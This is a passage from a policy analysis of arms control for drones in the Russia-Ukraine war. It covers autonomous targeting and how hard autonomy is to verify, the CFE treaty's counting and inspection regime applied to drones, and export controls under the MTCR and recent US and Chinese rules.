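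Ukraine is also developing drones that pick their own targets. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had used one in test strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Terminal guidance is in daily use, while full autonomy was still being tested in the summer of 2026. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within a few years.

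### Russell's scaling argument

Stuart Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, argues that autonomy matters most for the number of weapons a small group can launch. Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the essay in 2022. His argument compares two limits:

- with pilots: drones in the air at once ≤ number of pilots × drones each can fly
- without pilots: drones in the air at once ≤ budget ÷ price per drone

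Suppose a group has 20 pilots and 1,000 drones. If each pilot flies one drone at a time and makes three attacks an hour, the group needs almost 17 hours to use them all, and the defenders never face more than 20 at once. If the drones don't need pilots, all 1,000 can arrive together. Buying another 1,000 drones would then double the size of the attack instead of only making it last longer.

The first limit no longer applies to some weapons. Russia launches more than 200 long-range drones on an average night, many of them preprogrammed with coordinates, and light shows fly more than 3,000 small drones under central control. But these drones follow fixed routes. Autonomy lets attackers use drones in similar numbers against targets that move or whose position they don't know, including people. Russell therefore sees little difference between a few autonomous drones and a few piloted ones, apart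 from a greater risk of assassinations. He worries about large numbers of autonomous drones, which he thinks could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions.

### Would they be weapons of mass destruction?

Russell concluded that they would, and Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, has developed the argument. An army's drones must tell enemies from friends and real targets from decoys, but an attacker who wants to kill civilians doesn't need such good software. Autonomous drones also have no control link to jam, and jamming is the most important defence against small drones in Ukraine. Choussat expects weak states to gain the most, because they could threaten a whole city without nuclear weapons, and with more control than a biological weapon would give them. Fedorov uses a similar comparison to argue for building autonomous weapons. razomua.media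 quotes him as calling them "the new nuclear weapons", which will protect the countries that have them.

Drones without a radio link still have to get past guns, nets and interceptors. Choussat accepts that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets, but argues that a city is too large to cover and that its defences have to be in place before the attack. Ukraine's record against ordinary Shaheds shows what a prepared country can do, but those are large drones that fly long distances past many sensors. Small drones released close to a city would give much less warning.

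Reliability is a more serious obstacle for now. In one Ukrainian trial, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was feasible in one-off demonstrations but that "massive deployment" was nowhere in sight. Thousands of drones with the same software would share its weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one might fool most of them. These weaknesses don't always protect civilians. The drone in Zaporizhzhia missed its target but still killed three people, and Kateryna Bondar says the software on Ukrainian drones can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. That inability is a reason for an army to hold back, but it would not stop a terrorist.

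Logistics would limit a small group as well as money. Even if its drones needed no pilots, the group would have to obtain explosives, prepare thousands of drones and bring them within their short range of the targets, all without anyone noticing. Russell himself suggests that intelligence services should look for people who stockpile components or build assembly lines.

This reply is strong when applied to terrorists but weak when applied to a state, which has factories and soldiers to do the work. But a state may already have missiles that can devastate a city, and it would have to fear retaliation whether it used missiles or drones. The mass-destruction argument is therefore about forces that a government might build, which would be far larger than the group of about six drones used in the Zaporizhzhia attack.

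### A setting that an inspector cannot see

Russell's argument is a reason to defend the line between piloted and autonomous weapons, but the two are very hard to tell apart. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, points out that autonomy is mostly software and may be "just a setting" on a drone that a person can also fly. The V2U apparently has both modes, and Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters became autonomous when someone switched modes.

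An inspector who counted guidance modules would learn which drones could hold a target, but not whether a person had to pick it first. A flight test would reveal more, but only about the software on that drone that day. Schmidt's engineers have sent updates remotely to Bumblebee teams at the front, and an army could reinstall the earlier software on its drones just as easily after the inspectors left.

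Reading the code would be more informative, but Ukraine encrypts its software because Russia can copy drone hardware within weeks. An inspector would be asking for the part of the weapon its owner most wants to hide. Command systems are also hard to verify. Both armies say that a commander makes the final decision when software proposes a target, but Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, says in the Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026) that it is impossible to find out how far this is true. She adds that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests, so even an honest record of human approval might reflect little human judgement.

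Breakout would also be faster than under a cap on numbers. A country that legally kept a million drones with terminal guidance could secretly develop and test software for choosing targets. If the drones' computers were powerful enough, it could then convert the whole force with an update, without building anything. A treaty could avoid this by also banning the guidance modules, which inspectors could at least look for, although most are smaller than a bar of soap. But the ban would make piloted drones much easier to jam, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to give up such a cheap remedy while the other might keep it.

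## The Conventional Forces in Europe treaty: why counting worked for tanks

A drone's software is hard to inspect, but inspectors can verify a cap on numbers just by counting. The most ambitious attempt to cap conventional weapons was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990, as the Cold War was ending. Under the treaty, states got rid of more than 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other weapons, and for 15 years they could check one another's forces against official totals.

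### Five ceilings

Negotiators wanted to make a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe impossible. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990) therefore limits five kinds of weapon that either would need. Each alliance had the same ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Urals. The table compares these ceilings with the holdings each alliance declared in 1990, as given in SIPRI's *Verification of the CFE Treaty*.

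| Category | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO in 1990 | Warsaw Pact in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 24,366 | 31,713 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,228 | 41,832 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,744 | 24,754 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,708 | 8,368 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,594 | 1,662 |

The Warsaw Pact had to give up more than a third of its tanks, while both alliances could have added helicopters. No country could keep more than about a third of the total, which for tanks meant 13,300. Lower ceilings for the centre of the continent stopped either side from massing forces near the border.

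The treaty defines weapons by features that an inspector can see or measure. A battle tank weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a gun of at least 75 mm that can rotate 360 degrees. Artillery counts only if its calibre is at least 100 mm, a threshold that negotiators chose with verification in mind. William Megill, a Canadian military adviser, explained, "We couldn't go all over the place looking for every 81mm piece". The parties also agreed on lists of existing types, including 24 types of tank and about 100 types of artillery, and exchanged photographs of them.

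### Declarations, inspections and destruction

Every December each state told the others how many weapons limited by the treaty it had and where they were, regiment by regiment. Tanks, armoured vehicles and guns above the ceiling for active units went into storage depots, each with a continuous fence and no more than three gates. Apart from a few that needed maintenance, these weapons could leave a depot only after the owner gave 42 days' notice.

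The *Protocol on Inspection* set out how other states could check the declarations. Inspectors announced their arrival at least 36 hours in advance but named the site only once they were in the country. The host could not refuse the inspection and usually had nine hours to get them to the site. Each state had to accept inspections of 20 percent of its declared units and sites in the first 120 days, and of 10 or 15 percent in later years. Inspectors could also ask to search an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could turn down these "challenge" inspections.

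Hosts could still protect many secrets. They could shroud sensitive equipment, because inspectors needed to confirm only the weapons' number and type. They could also keep inspectors out of buildings whose doors were no more than two metres wide, and away from containers with any side shorter than two metres, since no tank would fit inside. This eased Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets, but did not remove it. According to SIPRI, the declarations alone revealed so much about where forces were that people sometimes called them "battle intelligence".

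States had 40 months to remove their surplus weapons, and foreign inspectors could watch. They cut up, crushed or blew up most of the surplus, and were allowed to convert some tanks into bulldozers or fire engines. By a review conference in May 1996, they had removed more than 58,000 weapons and carried out more than 2,500 inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* gives a total of about 6,000 inspections by the end of 2008.

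Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, gives totals for the weapons removed that range from 50,000 to more than 70,000, depending on the period. Some of the difference may come from voluntary cuts, which the Arms Control Association puts at almost 18,000 weapons. Germany, which had inherited East Germany's arsenal, met a substantial part of its obligation by selling or giving surplus weapons to NATO allies instead of scrapping them, according to IFSH, a research institute in Hamburg.

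### How the treaty ended

The Warsaw Pact dissolved before the treaty came into force in 1992, so it set ceilings for two alliances when only one existed. In 1999 the parties agreed on a version with national ceilings, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the treaty in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections. It withdrew from the treaty on November 7, 2023, and NATO announced that its members would suspend it.

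Graef attributes the treaty's collapse to Russia and the West failing to agree on Russia's place in Europe. The counting still worked, but it could not force states to comply. In 2010, ten years before it attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan was still declaring more weapons than its limits allowed. Dunay, in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not*, calls the treaty "a document of peace" because its rules could not cope with violent conflict.

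New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also relied on counting. According to the think tank NTI, it allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers, and each could check the other's numbers through inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and Washington had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

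### What made tanks countable

Five conditions made the CFE count possible:

- Large objects: a tank is hard to hide and easy to recognise. When the Soviet Union left surplus tanks in the open in Siberia, outsiders could count them.
- Few places to look: the 22 states declared 3,406 units and sites in total, 910 of them Soviet.
- Slow production: the negotiators dropped proposals to monitor factories. They could afford to, because a month's output adds little to a force of thousands of tanks.
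- No civilian twin: nobody but an army needs a tank.
- A harmless margin: states set out to detect violations large enough to matter militarily, because they knew they could not keep track of every vehicle.

The negotiators had more trouble with equipment that did not meet these conditions. They left out the Mi-26, a heavy Soviet transport helicopter, partly because it was so widespread that inspectors could have demanded to go almost anywhere. They limited bridge-laying armoured vehicles but not pontoon bridges, which travel on ordinary trucks and could be stored in civilian warehouses. A dispute also arose over the MT-LB, a Soviet armoured carrier, because Moscow said that 12,800 of them only towed guns or served as ambulances.

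Evasion was also visible because the weapons were large. Before the signing, the Soviet Union moved about 17,000 tanks east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. It also transferred three army divisions to coastal defence and argued that naval units were exempt. Western governments knew about both moves, so the dispute was over the rules rather than the facts. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to cut its other holdings by the number of weapons in its coastal and naval infantry units.

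Politics may explain as much of the treaty's success as the size of tanks does. Most of its members were shrinking their armies anyway. In January 2007 the treaty's NATO members held 60 percent of the weapons their limits allowed, and Russia held 82 percent. States so far below their limits had little reason to cheat, so inspectors never faced a determined attempt to rearm in secret.

### The same conditions for drones

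The table applies the five conditions to FPV drones and to larger one-way attack drones such as the Shahed-136.

| Condition | FPV drone | Shahed-type drone |
|---|---|---|
| Large object | No: it fits in a backpack | Partly: it is about 3.5 metres long |
| Few places to look | No: small workshops can assemble it | Partly: Russia relies on large plants |
| Slow production | No: Ukraine makes millions a year | Partly: Russia's 2026 order was reportedly just over 100,000 |
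| No civilian twin | No: camera and racing drones use the same parts | Mostly: few civilians need one, though many parts are commercial |
| Harmless margin | Yes: thousands more change little | Yes, up to several hundred |

The FPV drone fails four of the five conditions but does better than the tank on the last, because one hidden drone matters far less than one hidden tank. The Shahed is closer to what the CFE negotiators could count, but their access rules would not have been enough, because an escort could have refused to open a crate less than two metres high, and a Shahed can fit in one. A drone treaty would have to let inspectors open small boxes and enter ordinary rooms, which would expose more than CFE inspections did.

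The CFE treaty might have covered some drones. In *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, Altmann and Suter (2023) point out that the treaty's definition of a combat aircraft mentions neither a crew nor a minimum weight. A small fixed-wing drone with one bomb would therefore count the same as a bomber toward the aircraft ceiling. Altmann and Suter, physicists at TU Dortmund, doubt that armed forces would accept this. The ceiling for each alliance was 6,800 aircraft, and Ukraine, at its claimed rate, builds that many drones of all kinds in about six hours.

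### Illustration 1: the odds of finding a violator

Suppose that k of N sites break the rules and inspectors visit n sites at random. Each visit misses the violators with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of reaching at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

With 20 inspections and five violators, the chance of catching at least one is 88 percent if there are 50 depots but only 2 percent if there are 5,000 workshops. The formula allows inspectors to pick the same site twice. If they never do, the chance rises to 93 percent for the depots, and they would need about 1,700 inspections to reach 88 percent for the workshops. The CFE states together carried out about 6,000 inspections in 16 years.

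The CFE quotas lie between these cases. With 910 declared units and sites, the Soviet Union would have faced 182 inspections in the first 120 days. If five of the 910 were in violation, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 67 percent chance of visiting at least one of them. In practice, inspectors would have used intelligence to pick suspicious sites, which would have improved the odds.

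The 2 percent figure overstates the problem, because five workshops out of 5,000 cannot make many drones. If all the workshops shared an output of 10 million a year equally, five of them would make 10,000, less than nine hours of national production. A government would need 500 workshops to make a million drones a year in secret, and 20 random visits would again have an 88 percent chance of reaching at least one of them.

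Inspectors could, however, visit a workshop that was exceeding its quota and fail to notice. They can find an extra tank in a declared regiment by counting, but a workshop that makes twice its quota looks much like one that keeps to it, especially if it has already shipped yesterday's drones. If inspectors recognised a violation on only one visit in ten, the chance of catching at least one of those 500 workshops would fall from 88 percent to 18 percent.

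### Illustration 2: what a 30-day delay allows

At 10 million drones a year, the rate that Zelensky claims for Ukraine, a delay of 30 days before detection allows

10,000,000 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 820,000 new drones

A country that built 1,000 tanks a year would gain 82 in the same time, or 0.6 percent of the CFE ceiling for a single country. The treaty's other time limits also suited tanks better than drones. The 42 days' notice required to take weapons out of storage would be enough time to build 1.15 million drones, and the 150 days' notice required to leave the treaty would be enough to build 4.1 million.

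This calculation assumes that factories run at full speed from the first day. After some years of peace, a government would have to order parts and hire workers first, and a sudden rise in motor imports might reveal the buildup. An army that fights as Ukraine's does would also use up 820,000 drones in about a month. That many drones would not win a long war, but they could give an attacker a large advantage at the start of one, which is the danger the CFE treaty was meant to remove.

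### Alternatives to a head count

If nobody can count small drones, an agreement could limit something else about them. Altmann and Suter rank five options from the most comprehensive to the weakest, and want states to fall back on the next if they cannot agree on one:

1. Ban all weapons that attack without meaningful human control, whatever their size.
2. Ban swarms of autonomous armed systems.
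3. Limit armed swarms by the number, size, range and weapons of their members.
4. Ban armed drones smaller than a set size, for example 2 metres across, and missiles thinner than 69 mm.
5. Cap the number of small armed drones and missiles, using CFE procedures as a model.

The first two depend on checking for autonomy, which counting cannot reveal. The third has a similar weakness, because a hundred drones in crates become a swarm only when software coordinates them. Observers might see a forbidden swarm in an exercise or a battle but not in a depot. The numbers in both illustrations are a problem for the fifth.

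The minimum size is the most practical of the five for an inspector, who could check it with a tape measure. Inspectors would also not have to count drones to find a violation, since a single armed drone below the limit would prove one. Armies would have to use larger drones, which are easier to count. But a 2-metre minimum would ban practically every FPV drone, and Russia and Ukraine both depend on them. Altmann and Suter's list from May 2021 had only 24 armed types among 152 small drones, so armies would have given up much less under the proposal then than they would now.

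As a fallback, Altmann and Suter suggest a minimum size of 20 cm, or even 10 cm. Armies could accept this more easily because it would still allow ordinary FPV drones. It might prevent insect-sized weapons, which nobody has yet deployed, but it would not limit the cheap mass already in use. A soldier could also tie a grenade to a camera drone that is legal under any of these limits.

Limits on range or warhead would restrict the drones that can reach cities, but they are hard to check because operators can easily swap explosive for fuel. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, suggests that states could demonstrate what their drones can do, but warns that deception would be easy and that examining large numbers of drones would soon overwhelm inspectors. A maximum size might work better as a rough substitute. A drone needs wings and fuel to carry a useful warhead hundreds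 of kilometres, so a cap on armed drones above 2 metres would cover most long-range types but no FPV drones.

Counting launchers worked well for nuclear missiles because a silo or a submarine takes years to build. An FPV drone needs no launcher, and a Shahed launches from a simple rack that a workshop can weld and a truck can carry. A cap on racks would limit how many drones could launch at once, but a government could evade it almost as quickly as a cap on the drones themselves.

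Limiting military units is more promising, at least while drones need pilots. CFE inspectors could judge a regiment partly by comparing its equipment with the standard equipment for that type of unit, and in 1992 the parties agreed to politically binding limits on troop numbers. A similar agreement could limit specialist drone brigades, whose training grounds and barracks are easier to find than their drones. It would not cover ordinary infantry who learn to fly FPV drones, and it would lose its usefulness as software replaces pilots.

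Every attack drone needs explosives, which come from fewer, more specialised plants than motors and cameras do. But artillery uses far more explosive than drones. If each drone carried 1 kg, 10 million drones would need 10,000 tonnes, roughly the filling of a million large shells. A limit low enough to restrict drones would leave an army short of shells, while a looser one would let it move explosive from shells to drones.

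Storage rules might work for long-range drones in peacetime. States could keep them in declared, fenced depots, as they did with surplus tanks, and give notice before moving them. Satellites would have some chance of detecting a mass departure. The rules would do little to limit FPV drones, because the depots would account only for declared drones and a van can take hundreds to the border overnight.

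### Long-range drones and visible factories

The case for numerical limits is strongest for long-range attack drones. They are large enough to need assembly halls, and satellite images have shown Russia's plant at Alabuga growing. The CFE treaty counted weapons in service and ignored factories. A drone treaty would have to count weapons at the factory instead, which inspectors could do at the gates of a few assembly plants. The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by allowing each side to station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

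Breakout would also be slower. At the rate of Russia's 2026 order, a country could build about 8,200 new drones during a 30-day delay in detection. That is enough for 38 nights of attacks at Russia's November 2026 rate, but a hundredth of the figure for small drones.

A government could set up a second assembly line in an ordinary warehouse, and both Russia and Ukraine have reason to spread out their production, since each bombs the other's industry. A treaty could tolerate hidden production on a small scale. A hidden line that made ten drones a day would take three weeks to build enough for one of those November nights. To change the balance, it would have to grow many times over, and intelligence services could look for the extra workers, engines and deliveries it would need.

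A paper from the Austrian institute oiip (March 2025) suggested that the CFE treaty's definitions and procedures could one day inspire limits in a Ukrainian ceasefire. They could be adapted most easily for tanks and artillery, and perhaps for long-range drones if inspectors were posted at factory gates. Russia and Ukraine would then each have to let the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, stand outside plants it has spent years defending from attack.

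## Export controls on drones and their parts

Export controls need the agreement of the supplier's government, whereas posting inspectors at the gates of Russian and Ukrainian factories would need the agreement of both of those governments. Customs officers can also inspect shipments at the border without learning anything about the buyer's bases. But the controls fail if an important supplier doesn't take part, or if nobody can tell which goods will end up in a weapon.

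### A missile agreement applied to drones

The main agreement on drone exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), grew out of concern about missiles. The United States and six other countries set it up in 1987. Its members, now 35, try to slow the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes the regime as informal and voluntary. Members agree on guidelines and a list of controlled items, apply them through their own laws, and tell one another when they refuse a sale. They rely on their own intelligence to detect cheating.

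The list has two categories. Category I includes any complete drone or cruise missile that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should start from a "strong presumption" against exporting these, and they may not export the factories that make them at all. Category II includes many parts, as well as other drones that can fly 300 km, whatever they carry. Members have much more freedom to approve these exports.

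The definitions make it hard to understate a drone's range or payload. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the one-way distance a drone can fly on a full tank at its most economical speed and height, so a maker can't get below 300 km by fitting a short-range radio. Payload is everything on board that the drone doesn't need in order to fly. Governments must also consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload, since a drone that carries 400 kg for 600 km might carry 500 kg for 300 km.

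The table applies these tests to an ordinary FPV drone and to a Shahed-136, which weighs about 200 kg in total and usually has a warhead of about 50 kg.

| Test | Threshold | Shahed-136 | FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way range | 300 km | Well above: Iran's reached Israel, about 1,000 km away | Far below |
| Payload | 500 kg | About a tenth of the threshold | A few kilograms |
| Payload after trading away range | 500 kg over 300 km | Impossible, as the whole drone weighs less | Impossible |
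| Spraying equipment | Tank of more than 20 litres | None | None |
| Result | | Category II | Outside the regime |

A member could therefore sell Shaheds after an ordinary case-by-case review. The rule produces odd results. The Antonov An-2 crop dusters that Azerbaijan converted into drones in 2020 would probably count as Category I, because an An-2 can carry more than a tonne for several hundred kilometres, but the Shahed, which Russia launches by the thousand, does not.

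The 500 kg threshold made more sense when the worry was a single nuclear warhead. It applies to each aircraft separately, but ten Shaheds together carry as much explosive as one drone at the threshold and cost about $350,000. The regime has "catch-all" controls for items not on its list, but these too concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so a shipment of engines for drones with conventional warheads would not trigger them.

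The Missile Technology Control Regime also has gaps in its membership. Iran, which sold Russia its first Shahed drones in 2022 and then helped Russia build its own, is not a member. Neither is China, though it agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines.

### Did technology or politics weaken the regime?

Vaynman and Volpe divide the history of drones into two periods. The first runs from 1982, when Israel used drones to help destroy missile batteries in Lebanon, to 2006. They code military drones in this period as highly distinguishable from civilian ones. Civilian drones hardly existed, and a military drone such as the Predator needed bases and data links that civilian users didn't have. The MTCR dates from this period, as do similar limits adopted in 1996 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

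Their second period runs from 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its first commercial drone licence, to 2020. They code drones in this period as hard to distinguish by military or civilian use and deeply integrated into the civilian economy. In 2006, American agencies showed how little now separated the two uses when they turned a Predator into a disaster-relief aircraft by removing its weapons and advanced sensors. By 2019 the FAA had issued more than 1.1 million commercial licences. Only 7 percent of drone systems fell under the MTCR in 2012, and governments agreed on no new limits.

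This sequence fits their theory, but the MTCR never depended on telling military drones from civilian ones. Its thresholds are based on performance and apply to unarmed drones too, and an aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km is still easy to recognise. If the spread of civilian drones had undermined the regime, the rules on small drones should have weakened first and those on large military drones last, but Washington relaxed the rules on large ones first.

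The United States began asking for looser rules in 2017, but the other members rejected most of its proposals. In July 2020 it announced on its own that it would treat some Category I drones as Category II if they flew slower than 800 km/h. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as the kind of aircraft affected. US officials blamed the regime for being slow to adapt. All the regime's meetings in 2020 had been cancelled, and the Commerce Department explained that there were "no venues for further progress" (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

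The Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025 the Trump administration went further and began reviewing drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites an official who did not want to leave the market to Turkey and China, and a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

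These decisions were mainly about sales and alliances. Press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones, so American firms were losing sales to a policy of restraint that did not necessarily keep such drones from anyone. But the precedent may matter more. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that looser rules for drones could later be used to justify looser rules for conventionally armed missiles. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* welcomes that prospect and calls the selective spread of American missiles and drones "part of the solution".

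Technology better explains the loosening of US export controls on small drones. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences to sell commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members. In its notice (Federal Register 2026), the department cites "broad foreign availability" as a reason and predicts only 30 fewer licence applications a year, so the old rule can't have been restricting much trade. In August the department raised the endurance threshold for its national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours.

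According to the law firm Steptoe, the United States still controls any drone that can fly 300 km. It also keeps stricter rules for cheap drones fitted with advanced thermal cameras or navigation units, because a buyer could remove the equipment. Sales to military users in certain countries still need a licence.

The United States loosened its export rules for drones while making imports more expensive. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) reports new tariffs of 100 percent on imported drones that weigh 25 kg or more and 25 percent on lighter drones and components, with lower rates for several allies. Both measures are meant mainly to help American manufacturers rather than to keep drones scarce.

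### Foreign parts and sanctions

A country that can't buy complete drones can still buy parts. Investigators who took apart Iranian-made Shaheds in Ukraine in 2022 found mostly ordinary electronics, much of it from American brands. More recent Russian drones contain Nvidia computers and Sony parts. Western sanctions forbid selling these parts to Russia, but their manufacturers sell through distributors, and a trading company in a third country can buy the parts and resell them. Western governments have blacklisted traders in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates for doing this.

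Materials cross borders too. Early in 2026 a Chinese state-owned company supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of raw material for making carbon fibre for drones, according to *A war of drones*. If half of it became fibre and each airframe needed 20 kg, it would be enough for 1,150 drones, or about four days' production at the rate needed to fill Russia's reported order for 2026. An export control would have to stop dozens of such shipments to make much difference.

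Russia has expanded its output despite sanctions, launching more than 6,000 long-range drones in November 2026, though it might have built more without them. The effect of sanctions on price is also hard to isolate, because smuggling raises costs while mass production lowers them. If the restricted electronics in a $35,000 Shahed normally cost $3,000 and smugglers charged three times as much, the drone would cost $41,000, an increase of 17 percent that a government at war can pay. Late or faulty deliveries may disrupt production more than higher prices do, because a missing $20 chip can delay a whole drone.

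Russia and Ukraine both depend on China for small-drone parts, including the fibre-optic cable that protects some drones from jamming. China is the world's largest producer of optical fibre. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, calls China's supply of both sides a "dual-track strategy" by Beijing but gives no evidence that it is deliberate. The pattern would be the same if many competing Chinese firms were selling to whoever pays.

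The Drone Dominance Program excludes Chinese parts. Its deliveries have been late, and each drone costs roughly ten times as much as a Ukrainian one with terminal guidance. Wages, testing and profits must explain some of the price difference, and the two drones are not identical. Still, it seems that small drones can be built without Chinese suppliers, but more slowly and at a higher price.

### China's own controls

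China has more power over the supply of small drones than any treaty does. On August 5, 2026, it announced a strict case-by-case review of exports to the United States of any drones, key components and technologies on its control list. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.* (2026) gives national security and non-proliferation as the official reasons. An AFP report in Moldova Suverană, *China anunță reguli mai stricte privind exportul de drone cu dublă utilizare*, describes the measure as a response to American trade sanctions.

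Broader rules followed on October 19 and took effect on November 18. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) lists the thresholds, and the table compares them with the American rules from August.

| Item | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that fly 3 hours or more | Under national security controls | Need a licence |
| Drones that fly 30 minutes to 3 hours | Mostly free of licences if their range is under 300 km | Need a simple certificate for each shipment if they can fly in gusts of 46 km/h |
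| Drones with sprayers | Controlled above 20 litres | Controlled above 80 litres |
| Parts | Looser rules for many, such as propellers and chargers | Licences for specialised autopilots and for some engines and radios |

The two rival governments chose three hours of flight endurance as an important threshold within ten weeks of each other. Both were responding to a civilian market in which flights of an hour or two have become routine. China's limit for sprayers is also four times the MTCR's. A shared threshold could be useful for arms control even though nobody negotiated it, because inspectors could test endurance by flying a sample drone or measuring its fuel tank.

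Endurance is a poor measure of danger, however. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 km/h needs three hours to cover 540 km, while a drone flying at 500 km/h, the speed of Russia's Geran-4, needs about 65 minutes. The American rules address this with a separate range limit. China's rules address it partly by controlling turbojets with at least 400 newtons of thrust and aircraft engines with more than 16 kilowatts of continuous power. A Shahed's piston engine produces about 37 kilowatts, so exporting an engine that powerful from China should now require a licence.

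China also controls radio equipment that lets one ground station command more than 10 of the drones it regulates. This is one of the few export rules aimed at large groups of drones, but it would not cover autonomous drones that need no ground station.

By early December the new rules had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to affect the number of drones in Ukraine. Their effect on FPV drones will probably be small, since Chen's list contains no ordinary motors, batteries or cameras. Much also depends on how the rules are enforced. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its requirements. Officials can see the buyer's stated purpose in an application, but not where the goods finally go.

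A country that runs an export control alone can change it whenever its interests change. China could restrict supplies to punish the United States and ease restrictions for Russia, and neither Ukraine nor the United States could demand to see the licence records. A negotiated agreement would at least give the other parties a right to complain.

### Looking for a bottleneck

Export controls work best on parts that a weapon can't do without, that few firms make, and that civilians rarely buy. The table shows how well the main parts of small and long-range drones meet these criteria.

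| Part | Possible substitutes | Makers | Civilian demand | Bottleneck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small electric motor | Similar motors from other firms | Many, mostly Chinese | Large | Only if China acts |
| Battery | Many types of cell | Many, mostly Asian | Very large | No |
| Camera | Phone or security camera | Many | Very large | No |
| Optical fibre | Radio with terminal guidance | Many | Very large | No |
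| Autopilot | General-purpose board with free software | Many | Large | No |
| AI computer | Other small computers | Few for the best models | Large | No |
| Piston engine for a Shahed | Other light engines, after some redesign | Fewer | Moderate | Partly |
| Small turbojet | Piston engine, with a loss of speed | Few | Small | The best candidate |

Export controls can fail even when a part has few makers. Only Nvidia designs the Jetson Orin AI computer, yet it keeps turning up in Russian weapons because smugglers can buy it almost anywhere. Controls on advanced data-centre chips apply to far larger and more expensive equipment.

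The most important part of the autopilot is its software, which the MTCR deliberately exempts when it is in the public domain or on general sale. The regime also counts a part as "specially designed" only if it has no other function, so a motor that also fits a racing drone would not qualify. American rules are broader. The Commerce Department says a drone should be reviewed as a military aircraft if its maker adds even one feature for a military customer that civilian versions would not have. This covers purpose-built weapons but not civilian models that soldiers arm themselves.

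Inspectors had the same difficulty after the First World War, when the Allies tried to limit arms production in Germany. Many of the 7,000 factories there could make both military and civilian goods. Vaynman and Volpe write that inspectors were told to separate general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, but often could not. These inspectors had the powers of victors over a defeated country, which no export official has.

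Small turbojets are a more promising target for export controls. Russia would need about 57,000 engines a year to keep launching jet drones at the rate it did in late November, and an order of that size would be hard to pass off as a purchase for model aircraft. Russia could make the engines itself, but it would need time and skilled workers to replace a foreign supplier.

Denying Russia these engines would help Ukraine even if Russia simply went back to slower drones. In the last full week of November, Russia launched roughly 1,100 jet drones, and about 250 got through. Ukraine stopped 91 percent of the ordinary drones launched that week. If the jet drones had been ordinary ones and Ukraine had stopped them at the same rate, about 100 would have got through, assuming the defences could have handled the extra slow drones equally well.

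The strongest bottleneck may be further up the supply chain, in the neodymium magnets that nearly all small drone motors contain. China makes around nine-tenths of the world's supply. But electric cars, wind turbines and factory robots need these magnets too, so cutting supply enough to stop drone production would also hurt much of the civilian economy.

Such bottlenecks are easier to find in exquisite systems. The Patriot interceptor depends on a rayon fabric from one French company, whereas an FPV drone's designer can switch suppliers or redesign the drone around a different part. Few agreements limit parts, but that is weak evidence that such agreements are impossible. Vaynman and Volpe code semiconductors, satellite navigation and engines as widely integrated, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but they leave such technologies out of their main test. Governments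 had little to gain from limiting them, so counting the lack of agreements as support would make the theory look stronger than it is.

### The Arms Trade Treaty, the UN Register and tracing

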